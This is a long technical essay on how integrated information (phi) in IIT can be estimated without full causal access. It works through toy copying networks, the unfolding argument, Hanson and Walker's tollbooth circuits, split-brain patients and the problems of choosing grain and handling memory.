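# Estimating integrated information without access to a system's internal causal structure

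## What integrated information is and what computing it requires

Integrated information measures how far the causal workings of a system go beyond those of its parts taken separately. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built a theory of consciousness on it, beginning in 2004. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with integrated causal structure. Under this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it works as one thing. Computing integrated information as defined requires setting every unit of the system to every possible state and observing what the other units do. Hardly anyone who wants the number can do that, so people try to estimate it from behaviour or recordings.

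Doctors have the most pressing reason to want an estimate of integrated information, because some patients who respond to nothing may still be conscious. Tests inspired by IIT are already used on such patients. In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) rate these tests the most sensitive and specific now available, but call the quantities behind them "crude proxies", meaning that they are expected to rise and fall with integrated information but may differ from it by an unknown amount. Animals cannot describe their experience. AI systems describe experience fluently, but He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that a system that learned from human text reproduces the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hold that, if IIT is true, computers cannot be conscious in any meaningful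 sense, however cleverly they behave, because their hardware divides into small parts that each have a trivial amount of integrated information.

Many researchers reject IIT. In 2025 a group signing as "IIT-Concerned" repeated in *Nature Neuroscience* an earlier charge that the theory is pseudoscience, and Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute is a clash of paradigms. In *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) propose a way to continue the research without resolving this dispute. They distinguish "strong" IIT, which holds that consciousness is identical to integrated causal structure, from "weak" IIT, in which researchers only look for measures of integration that track and help explain features of consciousness in brains. They argue that existing experiments support only the weak version.

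### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a state before looking at it. A fair coin has 1 bit, two fair coins tossed separately have 2, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when you learn something else. If a second coin always lands the same way as the first, seeing the first gives 1 bit of information about the second, and if the coins are independent, it gives 0 bits.

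Mutual information is the same in both directions and doesn't show what causes what. Two thermometers in the same room share a lot of it, though neither affects the other. IIT is about causes, so calculating integrated information requires more than observation.

### The recipe

IIT starts from experience and works towards physics. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They take it as certain that experience exists, and add five axioms, which are properties they think every experience must have. An experience exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality), it is this particular one (information), it is a single whole (integration), it has definite borders (exclusion) and it has an inner structure (composition). The theory turns each axiom into a requirement on the physical system. Intrinsicality means that only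 the effects a system has on itself count. Information means that its present state must pick out one particular cause and one particular effect. Integration means that any cut through the system must change how it works. Exclusion means that overlapping sets of units are compared and only one of them qualifies. A reader can carry out the calculation even while doubting that these requirements follow from the axioms.

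The first step in the calculation is to choose the units, the time step and the states each unit can take. The units might be neurons, patches of cortex, transistors or simulated logic gates. Together these choices make up the grain, and the result depends on it. IIT's rule is to try every grain and keep the one that gives the highest value.

Next, the experimenter puts the whole system into one of its possible states, lets it run for one time step and records the state it reaches, repeating this until the probability of each outcome is clear. The experimenter then does the same for every other possible state. *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* specifies that everything outside the system must be held fixed throughout. Outsiders can almost never carry out this procedure. Putting a unit into a chosen state from outside is an intervention, which is different from waiting for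 that state to occur. Suppose a hidden third unit drives two others. The two will rise and fall together in any recording, and the experimenter can tell that neither affects the other only by setting each in turn and finding that the other doesn't change.

The results fill a transition table, called a transition probability matrix (TPM), in which each row gives the probability of every next state from one starting state. Four binary units have 16 states. IIT assumes that, given the previous state, each unit updates independently, so the table for four units needs only 64 numbers, one per unit per row. Twenty units need about 21 million. The table also assumes that the next state depends on the present state and not on earlier ones. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, regard this as a serious gap because brain activity has memory at the grains modellers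 typically use, and the theory does not specify what the table should contain for a system with memory.

Once the table is filled, IIT gives every state the same prior weight, including states that the system would never enter if left alone. Albantakis and colleagues defend this by arguing that the value must be a property of the system itself, so it cannot depend on which states an observer happened to see. This matters a great deal for anyone working from recordings, because a recording weights states by how often they occur, and some never do.

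The next step is to cut the system. A cut, called a "partition" in the literature, divides the units into parts and treats the connections between the parts as severed. The calculation replaces the signal that would have crossed the cut with noise in which every possible input is equally likely. Cuts have a direction, so one can sever the connections from A to B and leave those from B to A. IIT counts these one-way cuts because a unit that affects the others but isn't affected by them is not a real part of the whole.

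To measure the loss, take the system's present state and find the next state that it favours most compared with chance. (Strictly, this is the state for which the rise in probability, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by the probability itself, is largest.) Let *p* be the probability of that next state in the intact system and *q* its probability after the cut. The loss is then

*p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

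in units that IIT's authors call intrinsic bits, or ibits. The logarithm registers how much the cut lowers the probability, and the factor *p* discounts effects that the system brings about only now and then. A similar calculation runs backwards from the present state to its likely cause, and the smaller of the two losses counts.

The number of possible cuts in a system grows very rapidly as units are added. IIT uses the weakest cut, called the "minimum information partition". To find it, one divides each cut's loss by the number of connections the cut could sever, then picks the cut with the lowest ratio. Choosing by the smallest loss alone would nearly always select a cut through a single connection. The reported value is the chosen cut's undivided loss.

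### Small φ and capital Φ

The resulting number is φ, system integrated information, which IIT 4.0 uses to find where a conscious system begins and ends. One computes φ for every candidate set of units and, among overlapping sets, selects the one with the highest value. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues work through, φ is 0.13 for all three units together, 0.17 for one pair among them, and 0.04 for one unit alone. The pair is therefore selected, and the third unit counts as part of its surroundings.

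Structure integrated information (capital Φ) is computed afterwards, and only for the winning set of units. To compute it, one finds the cause and effect that every subset of those units specifies as a whole (a "distinction") and how these causes and effects overlap (the "relations"). Each distinction and relation has its own value, and Φ is the sum of these values. According to IIT, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, and the pattern of distinctions and relations is what the experience is like.

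φ and Φ can be wildly different in size. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, proves that for a ring of unreliable copying units, all in the same state, φ under the latest rules stays below 1 ibit no matter how long the ring is. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, on the other hand, conjecture that Φ for a large and densely connected lattice of units, like the one at the back of the human cortex, would be "hyper-astronomical". An estimate of one is no guide to the other.

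Older papers add to the confusion by using capital Φ for other quantities. In IIT 2.0 (2008), Φ stood for the information a system generates in passing from one state to the next, beyond what its parts generate. Researchers later adapted this version to recordings. In IIT 3.0 (2014), Φ already stood for the overall level of consciousness, but it was calculated with formulas that IIT 4.0 has since replaced.

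### Two networks that copy

A network of two units is enough to illustrate the calculation. The whole-minus-sum measure, an early one, is the easiest to work out by hand. It takes the mutual information between the whole system's present and next states, then subtracts the same quantity calculated for each part separately. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth describe a closely related measure in terms of how much better predictions are when based on the whole than when based on the parts considered independently.

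Call the units A and B, each of them 0 or 1. In the first network each unit copies the other. In the second, each copies itself. An experimenter who sets each network to its four states in turn gets this table:

| A, B now | A, B next, if they copy each other | A, B next, if each copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

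If the four starting states are equally likely, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state removes all of that uncertainty, so the whole has 2 bits of mutual information in both networks.

When the units copy each other, A's next state is B's present state. B is as likely to be 0 as 1, so A's present state gives 0 bits of information about A's next state, and the same holds for B. The measure is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits. (*Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) uses the same pair, which it calls a swap gate, and makes the same observation about A.) When each unit copies itself, A's present state determines A's next state, which gives 1 bit, and the same holds for B. The measure is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Larger systems can also have a value of zero for this reason. *On a Model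 for Integrated Information* (2010) proves, for the Φ of that period and with equal weights, that any network which splits into two groups with no influence on each other has a value of zero.

IIT 4.0 uses a different formula, and Tanabe has worked out both networks with it, using copying that can fail. Suppose each copy is correct with probability 0.75 and both units are now at 1. If they copy each other, the most favoured next state is again 1, 1, with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Severing the connection from A to B makes B's next state equally likely to be 0 or 1, which lowers the probability to 0.375. Severing both connections lowers it to 0.25. The losses are 0.329 and 0.658 ibits, which are equal per severed connection. IIT breaks such ties by taking the cut with the larger loss, so φ is 0.658 ibits. If each unit copies itself, φ is 0 because there is no connection between the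 units to cut. With the same noise, the whole-minus-sum measure also gives 0 for the second network, but it gives 0.377 bits for the first.

With perfect copying, the 2023 formula gives 2 ibits for the units that copy each other. But Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, have since capped φ at −log₂ *p*. They argue that a system which can go only one way from its present state has no alternatives, and so cannot make a difference to itself. At 75 per cent reliability the cap is 0.83 ibits and does not lower the score, but with perfect copying *p* is 1 and the cap is 0. The mutual copiers then score 0, like the self-copiers. By Tanabe's calculation, the mutual copiers' best score under the cap is about 0.75 ibits, when each copy is right 77 per cent of the time. Anyone quoting a value of φ therefore has to say which year's formula produced it.

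### Four levels of access

How much of this recipe someone can carry out depends on how far into the system they can reach.

The most limited access is to input-output behaviour, such as a chatbot's replies, a patient's movements on command or an animal's choices. The investigator may choose the inputs freely but cannot observe the system's units, and so cannot build the table or do the weighting and cutting that follow. Critics of IIT based their "unfolding argument" on this gap, since any network with feedback loops has a loop-free counterpart that behaves identically over a chosen stretch of time and has a φ of 0.

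Passive recording gives the investigator more access to the system, through a record of its internal units over time, such as electrical activity from many points in a brain. The investigator can choose among the recorded units and compare the whole with its parts statistically, as a substitute for a cut. But because the investigator doesn't set the units' states, the transition table lacks rows for any state that never occurred during the recording.

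The copying networks show that differently wired systems can produce the same recording when rows of the table are missing. If both networks start at 0, 0, they stay there, and their recordings are identical. If the mutual copiers start at 0, 1, they alternate between 0, 1 and 1, 0. Two unconnected units that each flip their own state at every step produce the same record, yet they are not integrated. Only the rows for 0, 0 and 1, 1 would distinguish these two wirings, and a system that starts at 0, 1 never reaches those states on its own. Real neural systems are noisy and visit far more of their states, but according to *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, getting a complete table from one is still nearly impossible because some states may not occur in any reasonable period of observation.

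To get around this, Barrett and Seth weighted states by how often they actually occur instead of equally. This makes the calculation feasible, but *Measuring Integrated Information* acknowledges that the result measures the system's dynamics rather than its mechanism. It describes what the system does, whereas IIT concerns what the system could do.

Recordings are also seldom complete, and a missing unit can make φ impossible to determine. He and colleagues studied networks of four units with one unit left out of the record. Even when the experimenter set the starting state, they found mechanisms that produced identical one-step data from the other three units, so more data of the same kind would not have distinguished them. Yet φ was 0 for some of these mechanisms and as high as 1.13 bits for others.

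A third kind of access comes from perturbing the system. In the clinical version, a magnetic coil at the scalp sends a pulse into the cortex while electrodes record the response, and the perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how varied that response is. Because the pulse is an intervention, what follows it can count as an effect and not just a coincidence. But it stimulates a whole patch of cortex at once instead of putting chosen neurons into chosen states, and it starts from whatever state the brain is in. Most of the transition table stays empty, the initial states are not weighted equally, and the procedure does not partition the system. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, which makes it useful at the bedside whatever its relation to φ. Barrett and colleagues object to calling it an approximation of Φ, since an approximation needs a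 well-defined target and a known bound on the error, and PCI has neither.

The recipe requires intervening on every unit, which makes it possible to fill in the whole table. Researchers can do this in simulated networks, and can nearly do it in an artificial neural network on their own computer, since they can overwrite its internal values at will. He and colleagues intervened on components inside language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, though to find out which components carry out a task, not to compute φ. According to IIT, however, the relevant system would be the physical machine, not the software network running on it.

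Even with full access to a system's causal structure, computing Φ still requires searching. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that nobody can compute Φ exactly for a realistic system, partly because it is hard to get a table at the right grain and partly because the searches over grains, candidate sets, distinctions and relations compound. Albantakis and colleagues describe their worked examples as extremely simple simulated networks, and Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has carried out IIT's calculation on any real physical system. The units in the toy networks cannot be divided further, whereas a neuron can be divided all the way down to its particles, and IIT requires a comparison across all of those levels to identify the right units.

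## Whether outward behaviour can fix the value

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to get about a system, and often the only evidence an outsider has. No amount of it can determine φ on its own, because a system with feedback loops can have a loop-free counterpart that behaves identically but has a φ of zero. Critics of IIT used these counterparts in the unfolding argument to conclude that nobody can test the theory. Someone who only wants to estimate φ can leave that dispute open, but they need to work out what else they would have to know to infer anything about φ from behaviour.

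### Unfolding a network

He and colleagues prove that one can always build a loop-free counterpart, or feed-forward twin, of a network of *n* units that has feedback and runs for *T* time steps. The twin consists of *T* + 1 copies of the whole set of units, arranged in rows. The experimenter sets row 0 to the original's starting state. Each unit in a later row follows the same rule as its original but reads its inputs from the row before. The twin does the same calculation as the original, but uses a new row of units at each step instead of reusing the same ones, so row *T* lands in each possible state with exactly the probability that the original does after *T* steps.

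Nothing feeds into row 0, so cutting every connection into it changes nothing. The loss at that cut is 0, which is the lowest possible loss, so φ for the twin is 0. Every smaller part of the twin also has a φ of 0, because the twin has no loops, and any group of units in a network without loops includes at least one that receives nothing from the rest of the group.

The twin must be much larger than the original system. To match four units for ten steps, it needs 44 units. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and if each counts as a single unit that updates every millisecond, a twin that runs for one minute needs more than 5 quadrillion units. It cannot run past that minute because it has no rows left.

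### From a corollary to an objection

IIT's proponents pointed out before its critics did that outward behaviour does not fix Φ. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, cited an older mathematical result that feed-forward networks can approximate the input-output behaviour of networks with feedback over a limited number of steps. They inferred that a feed-forward replica of the human brain could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, while having zero Φ (in the IIT 3.0 sense) and no experience. They called it a "perfect" zombie, after the philosophers' term for a being that acts as if conscious but feels nothing. Their examples of existing zero-Φ systems were networks that found faces in photographs and detected credit-card fraud. A language model's computation of each next word is also a feed-forward pass. They accepted this implication of the theory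 and concluded that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, and that with machines one has to examine the circuitry.

In 2019 Doerig and colleagues turned the same fact into an argument against the theory. Their premise is that the data of consciousness science are what subjects say and do. Unfolding a conscious subject's network would leave all of that unchanged, yet IIT would then predict that the subject is not conscious, so no data of this kind could favour the prediction. Albantakis, who defends IIT, states their conclusion in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). She writes that if one could replace a mechanism, even in principle, and thereby remove consciousness without changing any outward response, the mechanism cannot be necessary to explain the data. The argument also applies in reverse, since one can match a feed-forward system's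 behaviour with a system that has feedback and a positive Φ. It therefore threatens any theory that ties consciousness to a particular kind of wiring, including recurrent processing theory, which ties it to feedback between stages of perception.

Kleiner and Hoel generalised the argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Nobody observes another's experience directly, so they define falsification as a mismatch between what a theory predicts and what an experimenter infers from a report. If a theory predicts that a subject sees a dog but the subject sees a cat, the experimenter needs the subject's report, or some substitute for it, to discover the error. Suppose a second system gives the same reports as the subject, but the theory predicts a different experience for it. The experimenter will infer the same experience for both, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of them.

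### Two tollbooths

Tononi and Koch had noted that the twin is usually much larger than the original and works only for a limited time. A defender might say that this makes it too remote from any real brain to count against the theory. To answer this objection, Hanson and Walker's *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) uses automata theory, the mathematics of machines that step through a list of states, to construct a zero-Φ twin that is no larger than the original and passes through matching internal states.

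Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, then give an example that one could build on a table. A tollbooth lifts its barrier after eight quarters, so it has to keep count from zero to seven. Three bits are enough for that, and the two circuits differ only in which pattern of bits stands for which count:

| Quarters so far | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
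|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

In both circuits the eighth quarter brings the bits back to 000 and lifts the barrier.

The right-hand column shows ordinary binary counting with the lowest digit first. The first bit flips with every coin, the second flips when the first is 1, and the third flips when the first two are both 1. Influence runs only from left to right, and Φ is 0 in every state. Hanson and Walker chose the patterns in the middle column at random. In that sequence, each bit's next value depends on the other bits, and standard software for IIT calculations gives a positive Φ in every state, even though the two booths respond to a driver's coins in the same way.

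Both circuits have three bits, which largely answers the complaint about size. The example also answers the complaint about time. Hanson and Walker count a circuit as feed-forward even if a bit depends on its own previous value, so the counter can remember indefinitely and never runs out of rows. But a same-size twin exists only if the machine's states can be sorted into groups within groups, so that each bit can be updated without knowing the later ones. Here the first bit separates odd counts from even ones, and odd always follows even. Hanson and Walker show that a twin need not be larger, but they don't show that every brain has a twin of its own size. The circuits also never make mistakes, so under the 2026 cap on φ both tollbooths would score 0, as the perfect copiers did.

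Hanson and Walker use the tollbooths to pose a dilemma. If an experimenter infers consciousness from function, as sleep and anaesthesia researchers do when they take a report or a failure to respond at face value, then IIT is already wrong about one of the booths, because the two are functionally the same. If the experimenter infers it from the pattern of bits, the test is circular, because the only reason to think that the pattern matters is IIT itself. Hanson and Walker would require any measure of consciousness to stay the same under every change that doesn't affect the basis of the inference.

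### An exact pair with noise

The pair that He and colleagues built has noisy units, so it avoids the problem with the cap. It is also small enough to work through by hand.

In the first network, each of four units computes the parity of the other three, so it should switch on when an odd number of them are on. The units get this right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The experimenter's input is unit 1's starting state, and the output is unit 1's state two updates later.

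We can follow a signal through this network by writing "off" as +1 and "on" as −1. Parity then becomes multiplication, because the correct next state of a unit is the product of the three states it reads. An error flips the sign, so a unit that is right with probability *p* multiplies the correct state by a random sign whose average is 2*p* − 1. The averages for the four units are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70.

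After the first update, units 2, 3 and 4 each hold a product that includes the starting state of unit 1. At the second update, unit 1 multiplies those three products together. Its own starting state appears three times in the result, which has the same effect as appearing once, since (−1)³ is −1. The starting state of unit 2 appears twice, once through unit 3 and once through unit 4, and cancels, as do the starting states of units 3 and 4. The output is therefore the input multiplied by four random signs, whose product averages 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155. The output thus matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2 = 0.578, whatever the starting states of the other units.

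The second network is a chain, also of four units. Unit 1 is a fair coin, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly with probability 0.697. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two updates later. Unit 3 matches the input if both copies were right or both were wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578.

The two networks have very different values of φ. In the parity network, the weakest cut severs the three inputs to the least reliable unit, which makes its next state random. The favoured next state of the network has a probability of 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.440 when the network is intact and 0.282 after the cut. The loss is therefore 0.440 × log₂(0.440/0.282), or 0.28 bits, and it is the same in every state. In the chain, φ is 0 because nothing feeds into unit 1.

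Running more trials of this experiment cannot separate the two networks, because it only makes the estimate of the match rate more precise, and that rate is the same for both. He and colleagues state this as a theorem about error rates. If a test for integration gives a false positive on the chain at most 5 per cent of the time, it also comes out positive for the parity network at most 5 per cent of the time, because the data from both networks have the same distribution.

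The match holds only for a delay of two updates. After one update, unit 1 of the parity network depends on the starting states of the other three units but not on its own, while unit 2 of the chain is a copy of the input. From a suitably chosen start, one of these units is on with probability 0.78 and the other with probability 0.30. After three updates, the largest gap is 0.074. An experimenter who varies the delay can therefore rule out this chain. This does not show that φ is positive, because the row-by-row twin of the parity network matches it after every number of updates up to any chosen limit, provided that row 1 is read after one update, row 2 after two, and so on.

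Recording the internal units distinguishes the networks much faster. Suppose the experimenter sets the starting states and records unit 2 after one update, using a sensor that gets 10 per cent of its readings wrong. Unit 2 depends on units 1, 3 and 4 in the parity network but only on unit 1 in the chain, and in half of the starting states the two rules make opposite values more likely. About 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. These odds are for a choice between two fully specified networks. Measuring φ in an unknown network takes far more data, partly because φ can jump when a probability changes slightly.

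Whether behaviour can distinguish two networks also depends on their starting states, as it did for the copying pairs, and noise does not always help. Tanabe compares a ring of three copying units with a network in which two units copy each other and the third copies itself. Each copy is right 75 per cent of the time. If all three units start on, the two networks give the same probability to every possible next state of all three units, although φ is about 0.49 ibits for the ring and 0 for the other network as a whole.

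### What each side makes of it

He and colleagues take the pair to show that behaviour alone cannot distinguish two implementations, though other evidence might. Each equivalence they construct holds for a particular delay or recording, and a different recording or an intervention breaks it. Their conclusion seems right for estimating φ, because φ is defined by a system's mechanism and should be estimated from evidence about that mechanism.

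An interior recording can tell the tollbooths apart, which the critics never denied. They claim that even then nobody could find out which one is conscious, and the recording does not help with that. The unfolding argument bears on whether one can test the claim that φ marks out what is conscious. It also bears on whether one can measure φ, but only for someone who has nothing but behaviour to go on.

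Defenders of integrated information theory reject the premise that the data consist only of what subjects say and do. Albantakis argues that theories of consciousness are validated on healthy adults, who can check their reports against their own experience, for example by confirming that they saw a red light when they said they did. On her account, the unfolded twin would have no experience to check against, so its reports would not count as evidence in the way ours do. The position is coherent, but it will persuade only those who accept first-person experience as evidence, and a critic can reply that the twin would also claim to have checked.

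The twin matters less under the testing procedure Tononi and Koch describe. They would first check whether integration falls and recovers with consciousness in cases where there is little doubt, such as a healthy person going under anaesthesia and waking up. They would then test monkeys trained to report what they see, and only after that brain-damaged patients, unfamiliar animals and machines. They say behaviour is a "good first guess" for people and other products of natural selection, but may not be for a radically different architecture. This distinction is the best available reply to Hanson and Walker's charge that IIT's supporters rely on behaviour as evidence in the laboratory but reject it when discussing zombies. Supporters can do both without contradiction if they have a reason for treating brains and tollbooths differently.

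Some people who disagree with IIT about machines have also stopped treating input-output behaviour as a sufficient criterion. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. Kanai and Ma first made this precise by treating two internal states as the same if no sequence of future inputs could lead to different outputs. By that standard, an unfolded network, or even a giant table listing a reply for every possible history of inputs, is equivalent to the system it imitates. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) now call the standard incomplete and want the comparison to include how a system's internal parts respond when someone intervenes on them. They still hold, against IIT, that a computer simulation could be conscious if it had the right internal organisation. So one can hold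 that behaviour is not enough to determine what matters without accepting φ.

### What would have to be added

Behaviour could still be informative about φ if there were grounds for ruling out the zero-φ twins, and the system's size might provide them. Suppose a device has at most 100 units and responds to something that happened a thousand steps ago. A signal in a loop-free network of 100 units can be passed on at most 99 times, so the device must contain a loop. But the loop may be trivial, and the device's behaviour doesn't show that feedback joins its parts into a whole. The feed-forward tollbooth has a Φ of 0 even though it keeps a record of every coin, because each bit only holds its own value.

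One would also need a reason to expect integrated designs to be more common than unintegrated ones that do the same job, and evolution might provide one. A brain with few units has to reuse them, which favours feedback. Tononi and Koch also argue that when causes in the environment play out over many timescales, an integrated brain copes better than a set of isolated modules.

Experiments with artificial organisms, known as animats, support this. Edlund and colleagues (2011) evolved small networks that steered simple simulated vehicles through mazes. Tononi and Koch, citing this study and a later one, report that over 60,000 generations of selection, integrated information in the main complex (the set of units where it is highest) rose steadily as the animats became better adapted. Albantakis, who ran similar experiments with colleagues in 2014, says that integrated information rises over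 the generations when the environment is complex enough and the networks are under biological constraints, such as a limit on the number of units. She suggests this may explain why intelligence and consciousness occur together in living things even though, under IIT, one can exist without the other.

I think these results justify inferring that if two creatures evolved under the same tight constraints and one copes much better with a hard environment, that one probably has the more integrated brain. But they don't show how to calculate φ from a performance score. The experimenters found the trend only because they had the complete wiring of every animat and could calculate integrated information directly. Both studies also predate IIT 4.0, so the quantity that rose was not φ as the theory now defines it. And the trend is of little use for assessing a machine whose designers had units to spare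 and no reason to reuse them.

### Shared biology

For other people and closely related animals, the evidence includes similar behaviour and anatomy as well as shared ancestry. Tononi and Koch note that trained macaques perform much as human volunteers do in simple visual tasks, including signalling when they see nothing. They add that only an expert with a microscope could tell a grain-sized piece of mouse cortex from a human one. When the wiring is known to be similar, behaviour can help show what state it is in, such as whether an animal is awake or anaesthetised. This inference depends mainly on anatomy and weakens as the anatomy diverges. A bee has about 800,000 neurons, in feedback circuits up to ten times as dense as those of the mammalian cortex. Tononi and Koch leave open whether the part of its brain that guides it through a maze is more like our cortex or our cerebellum.

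The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose most of it to a stroke or an injury move unsteadily and slur their speech, but they don't report any loss of consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it has little integration as a whole. This explanation rests on anatomy and on simulations of small networks. If it is correct, one of the structures behind our most skilled movements has a low φ, and anyone who judged its integration by the sophistication of that behaviour would greatly overestimate it.

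Even within one person, behaviour may not match experience. A sleepwalker may walk and talk while it is doubtful that they are aware, and a dreamer can have a vivid experience while lying still. A person can also type quickly or adjust their grip on an object without attending to how they do it.

### Split-brain patients

Split-brain patients are the best-known case in which people have inferred unity, or its absence, directly from behaviour. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, and patients often fail to combine something shown on the left with something shown on the right. Tononi and Koch illustrate ordinary visual unity with the word HONEYMOON, which a reader sees as a whole rather than as HONEY on one side and, separately, MOON on the other.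 A patient who cannot combine the two halves seems to have lost this unity.

IIT predicts that if the callosal fibres were weakened little by little, the integrated information of the whole brain would fall until it dropped below that of each hemisphere alone. At that point, a minimal further change would turn one experience into two, one of them belonging to the hemisphere that is dominant for language. Tononi and Koch treat it as known that split-brain patients have two minds, but others don't accept this. Pinto and colleagues argued in 2017 that the patients' perception is divided but their consciousness is not.

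Tests of this kind seem unable to settle the matter on IIT's terms. A failure to combine HONEY with MOON shows that some information did not get from one place to another on its way to the patient's voice or hand. That could happen with one divided mind, two separate minds, or a single mind with a fault in the pathways leading out of it. Success would not settle the matter either, since two people who each see half of the word can put it together by talking. Tononi and Koch insist that two such people remain two minds, because the pair is far less integrated than either brain. They illustrate the point with a simulated system in which five small groups of units each have a Φ of 0.19 (in the IIT 3.0 sense), while the larger system the groups form by interacting has a Φ of only 0.03.

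Under the theory, whether a patient's mind is divided therefore depends on how the integration of the whole brain compares with that of each hemisphere, and nobody has measured either. The patients' errors seem like strong evidence of a divided mind largely because we already know that a surgeon cut the fibres between the hemispheres.

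## Choosing the units and rebuilding the transition table from recordings

To compare the integration of a whole brain with that of each hemisphere, an analyst would need recordings from inside the brain and a way to turn them into a transition table. Before building the table, the analyst has to choose the grain (the units, the time step and the states). For example, a unit could be a single neuron, which is on if it fired and off if it didn't, or a group of neurons, whose state is the number of times its members fired in some interval.

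### How the grain changes the answer

The choice of time step alone can reduce measured integration to zero. When two units, A and B, copy each other at every update, A's state passes to B and then returns to A. An observer who looks only at every second update sees each unit return to its own earlier state, so the transition table is the same as for two units that copy themselves. The whole-minus-sum measure falls from 2 bits at the finer time step to 0, and it is still 0 when the copying is noisy. If each copy is right 75 per cent of the time, A matches its own state from two updates earlier 62.5 per cent of the time, and B's state at that earlier moment doesn't help predict A's current state.

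IIT's rule of keeping the grain with the highest φ is meant to settle such conflicts. Albantakis and colleagues consider grains from brain regions down to quarks, and from minutes down to microseconds or less. A group of smaller things counts as a unit only if the group itself is irreducible. Without that condition, they say, one could "make something out of nothing", for example by grouping neurons that have no effect on one another.

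The winning grain excludes all the others over the same tissue. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), by proponents of IIT, gives the example of minicolumns, which are groups of about 100 to 1,000 neurons. If minicolumns are the units of the conscious system, then proteins, single neurons, brain regions and voxels (the small blocks that make up a brain scan) are not. So a value computed from voxels or electrodes is φ in IIT's sense only if the voxels or electrodes coincide with the winning units, and there is no particular reason to expect that they do.

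A coarser grain can give a higher or a lower φ, so an analyst can't correct for this by assuming the change always goes one way. Mayner and colleagues compare a pair of units with a single larger unit made from the pair. Which has the higher φ depends on how deterministic the system is, and the cap they introduced can keep the larger unit's φ from exceeding the pair's.

According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to do the search over grains. They add that there may be no highest value to find, because φ might keep growing as one divides the states more finely. In practice, people who compute φ state their units and time step at the start and report a value for those, as He and colleagues do for their simulated networks. This is reasonable as long as readers remember that studies with different grains measure different quantities.

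### When the next state depends on more than the present

A transition table lists the next state for each present state, without using earlier states. Suppose an analyst records only unit A of the pair that copy each other. A's next state is B's present state, which is the state A had one step ago. If the pair started at 0, 1, A alternates, and the analyst concludes that A flips itself. If the pair started at 0, 0, A stays at 0, and the analyst concludes that A copies itself. The analyst can't detect the error from either recording alone, because the present state perfectly predicts the next one in each. The two resulting tables contradict each other, even though they describe the same unit in the same network.

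In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) used this kind of dependence to object to IIT itself. They were writing about IIT 3.0, and one of their three objections concerned a distance measure that IIT 4.0 no longer uses. Their objection about memory still applies, and Barrett and colleagues restated it in 2026. Brain activity depends on more than its immediately preceding state at many levels, from electrical signals at the scalp to currents through channels in a cell's membrane. IIT takes the maximum of φ over all grains, so if φ is undefined at even one grain, the maximum is undefined too, even for an analyst who never meant to use that grain.

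Their example is a quantity that moves up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability. The analyst records only whether it is above some threshold. If it is one step above, it has an even chance of dropping back on the next step, and if it is any higher, it can't drop back on the next step. The probability of staying above the threshold therefore depends on the height, which the analyst hasn't recorded. Filling in the table's row for "above" requires averaging over all the possible heights, with a probability for each. The heights can't all be equally likely, because there are infinitely many.

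A defender of IIT could reply that the average exists whenever each coarse state corresponds to a finite number of detailed ones. The theory weights states equally everywhere else, so it could do so here. That would give unit A a definite row, with 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. It doesn't help with the drifting quantity, and Barrett and Mediano argue that a neuron's membrane voltage is similar because nobody can state exact limits for it. For the same reason, φ is undefined for continuous variables of this kind. An analyst could impose generous limits on the voltage, but the result might then depend on where the limits were.

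Barrett and Mediano also consider giving equal weight to every possible history, as well as every present state, and checking whether the value settles as the histories get longer. It doesn't settle for the drifting quantity, which can drift further over a longer history. They also reject using the frequencies found in a recording as weights, because the system's behavior might change as soon as the recording stops, so one could never know whether the recording had captured everything the system could do.

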